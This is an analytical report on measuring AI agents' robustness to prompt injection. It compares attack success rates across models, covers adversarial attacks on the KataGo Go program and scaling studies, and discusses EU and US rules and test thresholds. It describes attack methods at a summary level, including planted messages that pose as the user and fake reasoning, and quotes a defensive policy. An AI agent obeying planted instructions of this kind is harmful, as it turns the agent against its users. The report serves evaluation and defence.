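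Other results support this worry. The attacks that Jain and colleagues saved and replayed worked far less often on models they had not originally beaten. An attacker trained on Claude could therefore make Claude look less robust than it is and other models look more robust. But in the Arena, attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked very well on other models, so practice against a difficult target may produce attacks that work almost everywhere. It is unclear which effect is larger for Beam, and this may differ between models.

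The same problem affects comparisons between one developer's models. In the coding test, Gray Swan's attacker, Shade, did not adapt to Opus 5. It had practised on the same 40 scenarios with what Anthropic calls "a previous set of models", and Anthropic then used it on the new ones. If that set included Opus 4.8 or similar models, part of the twelvefold improvement may come from using an outdated attack. An attacker trained directly on Opus 5 would probably do better than 0.56%, but only a test would show by how much.

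The Beam test used 85 recorded sessions in which an agent was writing code or working as a personal assistant. Gray Swan replayed each session up to the point where the agent reads outside content and inserted an attack written by Shade, with up to 200 attempts per scenario. Reflection AI notes that a model can behave oddly when it continues a session another model began, which is a second reason not to compare models too closely.

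Reflection AI reports both the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios broken. It treats the first as a measure of how often an attack works, since Shade deliberately explores many dead ends, and the second as a measure of whether a determined attacker can find any way in. Injection attempts on Beam rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could still find a working attack in most scenarios.

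Reflection AI also ran a much easier test itself. It planted one fixed message in the material for tasks from AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn. The message pretends to come from the user and asks the agent to do the attacker's task first. Reflection AI then added a short policy to the agent's instructions, telling it to treat tool outputs as data and ignore any instructions in them. These are some of its results for 11 models that anyone can download:

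| Model | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDojo tasks, with policy | AgentDyn tasks | AgentDyn tasks, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

A few sentences of instructions cut the attack's success rate against Inkling 1T from 43.4% to 1.1%, with no loss on ordinary AgentDojo tasks. The improvement is worth having and takes little effort, but it also suggests that the attack is easy to stop. The adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues beat two defences of this type that had done well against AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Reflection AI does not claim that its results cover attackers who adapt.

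Muse Glimmer looks as robust as Beam on the first benchmark and much weaker on the second, although the planted message was the same. On these tests, Beam seems nearly immune with the policy in place, while Shade could find a way to hijack the model in most of its scenarios. Someone who saw only the first result would be badly misled about what an attacker could do.

### What developers disclose

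Anthropic and Reflection AI both publish enough to show how their results depend on the test. In the table below, the Opus 5 figures are with thinking on and without safeguards, and the figures for Beam's fixed message are without the policy.

| Model and test | Who ran the test | Result by attempt | Result by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Shade, coding | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's tool | 0.56% | 13 of 40 within 200 attempts |
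| Opus 5, saved Arena attacks | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's attacks | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Beam, one fixed message | Reflection AI | 3.1% and 3.6% | Not applicable |
| Beam, Shade | Gray Swan, for Reflection AI | Rare successes | Most scenarios within 200 attempts |

None of these tests is fully independent of the developer. Anthropic ran its own test, though an outside company supplied the attacks, and Reflection AI commissioned its test from Gray Swan. The Arena comes closer to independence because the UK and US government institutes worked on it, but developers helped sponsor and design it.

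OpenAI discloses less about how often its models and safeguards stop attacks, but outsiders have measured some of this themselves. According to VentureBeat, the testing company Promptfoo found that jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% in longer conversations, and OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figures. These attacks came from users rather than planted instructions, but their success also depended on how long the attacker could continue.

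The 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. Anthropic's method does not obviously favour Claude. It tested its own models without additional safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had additional safeguards. It also cautioned against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro directly with the others, because that model was included in the competition that produced the attacks. However, companies choose which benchmarks to publish, and Opus 5 had the best score of any model on this one.

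Anthropic reported both that 0.56% of attack attempts in coding succeeded and that attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The first figure alone sounds much better, so a customer comparing Anthropic with a developer that publishes only that figure could easily choose the wrong model. The most useful addition would be the attack success rate in each scenario, with a description of what the agent was doing. Deployers could then look for the scenarios closest to their own use, and other researchers could check whether the same scenarios stay weak from one model to the next.

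Most of these tests also use simulated tasks, whereas real attackers target finished products. Anthropic's earlier system cards included results from a bug bounty, in which people earn money for breaking the latest model directly, but the bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when its card came out. Reflection AI has entered Beam in a three-week public bounty in which people attack agents in the software that customers use. Such a test would include the filters and permissions that the Arena left out, and attackers could adapt to the current model rather than earlier ones.

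## Whether robustness grows with capability

If greater capability alone makes AI systems harder to hijack, a separate robustness condition adds little. Developers would meet it by building better models, which they want to do anyway, and deployers weighing the risk of attack against other risks could expect it to shrink. But if robustness doesn't follow from capability, the agents that people most want to leave unsupervised may be as easy to hijack as weaker ones. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go, where programs play far better than any human.

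### A program that beats champions and loses to a poor player

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches ahead. The amount of search is measured in "visits" per move, roughly the number of positions the program examines.

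There were good reasons to expect KataGo to be robust. Its opponents always try to make it lose, so playing well should already include resisting attack. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that played only against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. It used that network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program in ordinary self-play predicts its opponent's replies with its own network. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

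The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing when doing so ended the game in a loss. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But when they trained a new adversary against this version, it found a completely different attack.

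In this "cyclic" attack, the adversary builds a group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

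The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Yet amateurs beat the adversary. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from game records and used it, without a computer's help, to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

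### Three attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

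Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether stronger defences would hold. They expected Go to be a favourable case, because a player has few legal moves to choose from and people can easily teach a beginner to avoid the cyclic attack. They tried three defences:

- KataGo's own remedy, with more than twice as much training on cyclic positions as the version that Wang and colleagues had beaten.
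- Nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo then trained against them.
- A new program built on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches.

All three defended well against the original adversary, but each lost to adversaries that the researchers trained against it. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research organisation FAR AI, supplies the 27% figure in this table.

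| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
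| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Same separately trained adversary, after more training | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which does not involve rings, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating earlier positions.

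KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups. The transformer's defeat suggests that this is not the full explanation. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays against an equally strong copy of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

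*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that combining convolutional and transformer layers in one network cut the cyclic adversary's average success from 70.44% to 23.91%. That is a large improvement, but KataGo's first repair reduced the same adversary's success to almost nothing before further training of the adversary restored it. The new design's resistance remains uncertain until someone trains an adversary against it.

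The defences did increase the computing power needed for an attack. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them, so repairing any one known weakness takes relatively little, but there are many weaknesses. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program and still found a ring that the program misjudged. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

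Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Language models have at least one advantage over them, since a developer can warn a language model about an attack in words. The Go results still rule out the simple claim that a sufficiently capable system will be robust, because KataGo lost to an attacker that amateurs could beat, even though it was far better at Go than those amateurs.

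### Larger language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2024) found that, without specific safety training, larger models were sometimes more robust than smaller ones and sometimes not, depending on the task. Attackers succeeded more often when they used more computing power, even against models that had trained on attacks.

The study also compared what each side gets for its money. Suppose a developer spends an amount of computing power D on training a model against attacks, and A is what an attacker must then spend to keep the same success rate. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relationship was a line with a slope below 1, so roughly

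A = c × Dˢ, with s less than 1,

where c is a constant. If s were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, a developer who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much. If both sides doubled their spending, the attacker would gain.

This advantage was smaller against larger models. If the trend continued, sufficiently large models trained on attacks could take more resources to attack than to defend. That would support the idea that capability helps, but it is an extrapolation beyond the model sizes studied, and the models would still need the training. Larger models also learned from fewer examples of attacks, although their training took more computing power overall.

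The computing power needed to attack a model can be a misleading measure of its robustness. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured the computing power needed to jailbreak three Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Larger models took more computing power to attack, but their resistance did not improve to the same extent, and the benefit of size depended on the type of attack. This is partly because an attacker has to run the model on each attempt. A model 14 times larger takes roughly 14 times as much computing power to run, so attacking it takes more computing power even if the number of attempts stays the same. A criminal who queries a commercial model through its public service doesn't pay for that computing power directly.

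Safety training can make a model much more robust without changing its size, but it helps more against some attacks than others. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) compares versions of one Qwen model with different safety training. PAIR and TAP, two automated methods that write readable jailbreaks, succeeded 45.0% and 48.8% of the time against the original model, but 7.2% and 10.0% of the time against a version trained in a contest with an attacking model. The success rate of GCG, the token-tuning attack, fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. Another training method did slightly better against GCG, at 23.4%, but much worse against PAIR and TAP, at 37.2% and 40.3%.

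These three language-model studies concern jailbreaks or simpler tasks such as spam detection, so they are only indirect evidence about planted instructions.

### Capability and robustness in the Arena

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but the correlation (−0.31) was not statistically significant (p = 0.3).

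This result is weak evidence against a link between capability and robustness. With only 13 models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.55 to be significant at the 5% level. The data are consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.73 to +0.29, a range that runs from a fairly strong benefit of capability to a mild disadvantage. A science test may also poorly measure the abilities an agent needs to recognise a planted instruction.

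Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. Training a model to resist attacks isn't always enough, though. The open-weight models were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models, and one of them was SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist prompt injection.

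Within the Claude 4.5 family, robustness seemed to rise with capability. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the three. Only Haiku had thinking turned on, which slightly confounds the comparison.

Newer models can also be much more robust than their predecessors. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Entrants had developed some of these attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made the test somewhat unfair to it. But at most 369 attacks came from that model (nine in each of 41 scenarios), and even if all of them worked on it again, about 36% of the rest must have worked too. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore clearly more robust against these attacks, though the comparison doesn't show whether this came from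 greater capability or from training against injection.

### Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5

In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, as in the Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models were more robust. On the benchmark of saved Arena attacks that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 5, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, the most capable variant, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. However, the rate against GPT-5.5, from the previous generation, was 20.8%, so Sol was almost no improvement over it.

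Anthropic's own models don't follow a simple order. The next table gives results with thinking on and no safeguards outside the model. The first three columns of figures show the share of attack attempts that succeeded, and the last shows the chance of success within 15 tries.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser | Saved Arena attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 2.6% |
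| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 5.5% |

Mythos 5 is more capable than Sonnet 5, but browser attacks succeeded about 32 times as often against it. The gap spans many scenarios, with at least one attack working in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios against Mythos 5 and in 9 against Sonnet 5. On computer use and the saved Arena attacks, however, Mythos 5 is more robust. Whether the more capable of these two models is also the more robust therefore depends on the test.

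Opus 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8 and more robust in every column. This is consistent with robustness growing with capability, but Anthropic may also have improved its training against prompt injection between the two models, since it calls preventing such attacks one of its highest priorities.

### More time to think

A developer can also give an existing model more computing power each time it acts. KataGo uses it to search more positions, and language models use it to reason before they answer.

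More search helped KataGo but did not solve the problem. The original cyclic adversary's win rate fell from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million, where a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. More search worked better when combined with training on attacks, as when the December 2023 network's losses fell from 65% to 27%. But the defender has to run the extra search on every move of every game, while the attacker trains only once.

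In language models, thinking has had mixed effects. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the Arena attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with thinking and 35% without. Some of the attacks had come from the thinking version, which should have put it at a disadvantage, so the true benefit may be larger. Anthropic's results for its own models vary much more:

| Model | Coding, with / without thinking | Computer use, with / without thinking | Browser, with / without thinking |
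|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% / 0.41% | 0.54% / 0.39% | 3.70% / 4.30% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% / 0.29% | 2.25% / 6.04% | 0.93% / 1.01% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% / 17.44% | 7.14% / 6.21% | 31.5% / 17.8% |

Thinking made Opus 4.8 much more robust in coding but much less robust in the browser. The number of scenarios with a successful attack fell from 38 of 40 to 23 in coding and rose from 60 of 129 to 81 in the browser. These differences are too large to be chance. Thinking made little difference for Opus 5 in any of the tests.

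Anthropic doesn't explain the reversal. Thinking could help a model notice that an instruction did not come from its user, but it could also give the model more opportunity to find reasons to comply. In the Arena, the most successful of 27 strategies, planting fake reasoning that looked like the model's own, worked in 4.3% of attempts. Most of the models there had thinking turned off, so it isn't clear whether this strategy works better or worse when thinking is on.

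### Separating the explanations

Size or general capability could explain how robustness ranks within the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.6 families, but not why Sonnet 5 did so much better than Mythos 5 in the browser tests, or why superhuman Go programs keep losing to attacks that use rings of stones.

Targeted training has the best experimental support, because researchers have varied it while keeping model size fixed. It could also explain the browser results if Anthropic trained Sonnet 5 more heavily on that kind of attack, but Anthropic doesn't say if it did. The browser environments never appeared in training, so Sonnet 5 could not have memorised them.

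Differences between the tests probably account for some of the reversals. People wrote the browser attacks, while an automated tool generated the others, and a model may resist one attacker's style better than another's. The computer-use test had only 14 scenarios, so one or two poor results can change a model's rank.

The coding results may also reflect outdated attacks, because Anthropic's attacker had practised on older models. KataGo looked secure for the same reason whenever its developers tested it against the previous adversary.

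A developer could distinguish between these explanations by training two copies of several sizes of model from one family, one copy with examples of planted instructions and one without. Testers would run all the copies on the same coding and browser scenarios, with thinking on and off. They would train a new attacker against each copy, with the same number of tries and the same amount of compute, and also replay one fixed set of old attacks.

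If robustness comes from capability, the larger models should do better even without targeted training. If targeted training matters most, the trained copies should do better at every size, and the gap between large and small untrained models should be slight. If the apparent progress comes from outdated attacks, it should shrink when fresh attackers replace them. If a model's rank still changed between coding and browser tasks when the attackers were equally well trained in both, the model would have task-specific weaknesses.

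The full experiment would take a lot of resources, but the most urgent part would take fairly few. Anthropic could train its automated attacker directly on Opus 5 and rerun the same 40 coding scenarios. If the attacker's success rate stayed near 0.56%, the improvement over Opus 4.8 would be real. If it rose to around 7%, most of the twelvefold gain would have come from the choice of attacker.

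## What laws require and how a threshold could be set

The EU's AI Act will require AI systems that it classes as high-risk to resist attack, but it sets no numerical standard. Article 15 covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. In the official text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" and "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance".

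The paragraph on accidents covers a server timeout, and the one on attacks covers an instruction that a stranger plants in an email. A jailbreak is harder to classify because the attacker is allowed to use the system. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) groups jailbreaks with attacks.

Unlike researchers, the Act separates "robustness", meaning resilience to accidents, from resistance to attack, which it puts under "cybersecurity". A provider could therefore truthfully report good robustness under the Act without testing any attacks. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness but doesn't mention cybersecurity in that provision, so tests of resistance to attack would have to qualify as "other relevant performance metrics".

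### What "appropriate" means

Article 15 requires protection against attack to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte and colleagues interpret this as not requiring a complex model to resist every attack, because nobody can foresee them all and attackers adapt to defences. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the remaining risk must be acceptable.

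The reference to the state of the art could help providers of easily hijacked agents. No known defence reliably stops prompt injection, so a provider might argue that its agent is as secure as current methods allow. The requirement that the remaining risk be acceptable should defeat this argument for uses in which the agent can do serious harm. The provider would then have to remove some of the agent's powers or not sell it for those uses.

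Nolte and colleagues think the Act is slightly stricter about accidents than about attacks, since "as resilient as possible" seems to set a higher standard than "resilient". They suggest this is because providers have more control over faults than over attackers. But the wording could also be read the opposite way, because "as possible" excuses failures that nobody could have prevented. A lower standard for attacks would be hard to justify for an agent that reads strangers' messages.

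The condition applies to the whole system. Under Nolte and colleagues' interpretation, assessors should examine each component separately, including the model and its training data, and combine the results. This approach could miss weaknesses in the connections between agents, like the one exploited in the job-applicant attack on CaMeL.

### Which systems the rules cover, and when

The Act classes a system as high-risk based on its intended use, not on whether it acts alone. A model that screens CVs, which an applicant might trick with a hidden line of text, would normally count because employment is one of the listed areas. An assistant that manages someone's private email normally would not, even if it could delete messages without asking. The Act therefore doesn't require all autonomous systems to resist attack.

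The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 to systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent summary of the amendment, the rules were postponed because technical standards and the bodies that assess systems were not ready.

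Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption makes more sense for accidents than for attacks, because an unchanged agent should handle timeouts as well as before but becomes easier to hijack as attackers learn how.

The amendment also treats a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if the system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, and meets certain conditions in that law. How much this protects users of agents will depend on whether the people applying those conditions look for planted instructions as well as ordinary software flaws.

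### Adversarial testing of general-purpose models

Developers of the largest models have a separate duty under Article 55. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires developers to evaluate these models, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". An accompanying recital allows testing by the developer's own staff or by independent outsiders. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

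A developer satisfies this duty by testing, recording the results and dealing with the systemic risks it finds. Article 55 sets no maximum attack success rate. The tests are meant to find large-scale harms. These might include a text that could hijack millions of copies of an agent at once, but they don't include one hidden deadline email.

Article 55 requires the developer of a large general-purpose model to test it against attackers. Nolte and colleagues point out that it has no matching requirement for resilience to accidents, so the developer has no explicit duty to check how the model handles noisy data.

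### A draft European standard

A technical standard could make "appropriate" much more precise. If the Commission accepts a standard, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards by 30 April 2025. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was still a draft in the summer of 2026, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists its public enquiry as running until 15 July.

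StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, the catalogue entry for the draft, states that the draft will provide "objective criteria" for decisions about technical solutions. Such criteria need not be numerical. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a guide to complying with the Act, divides the evidence into yes-or-no items, such as whether the provider has evidence from security tests, and items that need judgement, such as whether the protection is strong enough. For an agent, the question of whether protection is strong enough is the harder one.

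Under a temporary measure described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC can also skip the final vote on a standard if the enquiry goes well, and deal with comments in the next version. If they do this for prEN 18282 and an expert objects that its tests are too weak, the tests might be published before they are corrected.

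### Results, processes and reports

US guidance on adversarial attacks is mostly voluntary. NIST's taxonomy (AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues) gives testers a shared vocabulary for describing an attacker but sets no requirements. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, sets out a process under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations that adopt it evaluate and document their systems' security, but they choose how much risk to tolerate.

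The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has run experiments on agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. It concluded that evaluations need to be adaptive (NIST). In January 2026, CAISI issued a request for information asking companies and researchers how to measure and improve the security of agents (NIST, 2026). The request imposes no duty.

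Vehicle regulation comes closer to a precondition. Under UN Regulation 155, an approval authority first certifies the manufacturer's system for managing cybersecurity, for up to three years. The manufacturer must then assess the risks to each vehicle type, protect against them and test the protection before the authority approves it. The EU has applied the regulation to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. An authority can refuse approval, but the regulation sets no numerical limit on how often a car may misread an altered road sign, for example.

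| Rule or guidance | Binding? | What it mainly demands |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | A result, but only an "appropriate" one |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, since August 2025 | A process and a report |
| NIST AI 100-2 | No | Nothing; it supplies definitions |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | A process |
| CAISI's work on hijacking | No | Nothing; it offers advice on testing |
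| UN Regulation 155 | Yes, in countries that apply it | A process that an authority checks before sale |

None of these rules sets a numerical limit on successful attacks. This is defensible, since they cover everything from toys to credit scoring and no single number would suit every use. But it means a company cannot tell in advance whether its agent is robust enough.

### What a threshold has to name

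A limit such as "no more than 2% of attacks may succeed" means very little by itself. The table shows what else a usable threshold would have to specify, with invented values for an email assistant.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Controls the text of one incoming email, knows the assistant's design and can practise on a copy |
| Number of tries | 200 in each scenario |
| Unit counted | Scenarios in which at least one try succeeds |
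| Safeguards | The filters and permissions that customers receive, switched on |
| Severity of harm | The assistant misfiles a message that the user can still find |
| Permitted autonomy | The assistant may file mail without approval but may not send or delete it |
| Retest date | After six months, or sooner if the model, tools or instructions change |

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 show that these choices can determine whether a model passes. In the coding test without safeguards, the model would meet a limit of 1% of attempts but not a limit of 10% of scenarios. In the browser test, it would meet a limit of 5% of scenarios only with safeguards.

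The threshold should account for severity and autonomy because the same attack success rate can be tolerable for one action and not for another. An assistant that passes the test in the table can be allowed to file mail. If its owner later connects it to a bank account, a hijack could do far more damage, and the earlier test didn't measure whether planted text can trigger a payment. The owner would need a new test with a stricter limit.

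Deciding when to retest an agent requires a clear record of what was tested. Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025) note in *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* that agents are harder to label by version than ordinary software, because they combine many connected parts and don't always behave the same way twice. They propose an inventory of each agent's components, like the lists software companies keep to track vulnerable code. A deployer could use this inventory to tell whether its agent has changed since it passed.

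Testers can establish whether an agent meets the 2% limit, but whether 2% is the right limit depends on how much harm people will accept in return for the agent's work. The people who would bear the harm, often including the deployer's customers, should have a say in setting the limit.

### What a perfect score proves

Attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios against Opus 5 with its safeguards on, but the true rate for scenarios of the same kind could still be about 2.3%. This upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the highest rate p at which n independent scenarios would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time:

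p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

At 99% confidence, the limit for 129 scenarios rises to 3.5%.

Perfect scores are not surprising even for agents with real weaknesses. If attackers could break 1% of scenarios, a test with 129 of them would find no failure 27% of the time. Stricter limits need much larger tests:

| Highest rate to be ruled out at 95% confidence | Scenarios needed, with no successful attack |
|---|---|
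| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

Requiring a perfect score also fails many good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, a quarter of the 2% limit, would get through 149 scenarios without a failure only 47% of the time. A test of 313 scenarios that allows two failures gives the same protection against bad agents, and the good agent would pass it 79% of the time, but testers would have to do about twice as much work.

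These calculations assume that the scenarios are independent and represent the agent's real work. But people usually write the scenarios, often by varying a few basic situations. If 129 scenarios were close variations on 20 situations, the test might provide little more evidence than 20 independent scenarios, and the upper limit would be about 14%.

The calculations also apply only to the attackers who took part, using the methods and number of tries they had. A bound of 2.3% sets no statistical limit on how often a new method could succeed. Spotlighting, for example, did well against fixed attacks but failed against an adaptive one. Testing more scenarios with the fixed attacks would only have measured their low success rate more precisely.

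Testing alone cannot justify a threshold for very serious harms. If a company could tolerate a successful attack in only one scenario in 10,000, it would need to test about 30,000 independent scenarios, and the result would no longer hold once somebody invented a better attack. It would do better to make the harm impossible, for example by giving the agent no way to make large payments. A numerical threshold is most useful for moderate, reversible harms.

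### Training to the test

The main objection to a numerical threshold is that developers will train their agents to pass the test. Once permission to sell a product depends on a score, a developer gains more from raising the score than from stopping attacks the test doesn't measure. An agent might learn to ignore an instruction in the testers' wording but still obey it when it is reworded.

Training an agent on attacks removes real weaknesses, but it becomes a problem when the agent's score improves more than its robustness. KataGo's first repair, for example, stopped the old adversary but not a retrained one.

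Hidden tests are one way to counter training to the test. An agent can't memorise scenarios its developer has never seen, and a large gap between its scores on public and hidden scenarios would show that it had been trained on the public ones. An independent body would have to run the hidden tests. The 2026 amendment makes the EU's AI Office responsible for testing some high-risk systems before sale and has it delegate the work to outside assessors, who could keep a set of scenarios hidden from developers.

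But test scenarios can become less secret with use. When testers attack a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer may be able to read the attacks in its logs. Even a pass or fail result reveals some information if the developer can try again. Repeated attempts also make it easier to pass by chance. An agent with a true failure rate of 2% has about a 5% chance of getting through 149 scenarios without a failure, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests, even with new scenarios each time. Developers should therefore have to register each test in advance and report every result.

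New teams of attackers make it harder to train an agent just to pass the test, because they can change their methods when the old ones fail. They also make scores harder to compare, since this year's team may be better than last year's. Testers can partly correct for this by having each team also attack the same unprotected agent. Cost is a bigger obstacle. Nichols and colleagues describe the knowledge needed to attack agents well as rare and quickly outdated.

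Requiring renewal, as the proposal for agent certificates does, limits how long anyone relies on an old test result. A new model or tool should also trigger a test. Developers who update their agents every few weeks may find this impractical. They could run a short test after small changes and save the full test for new models or powers. The agent would go back to asking for approval until it passes.
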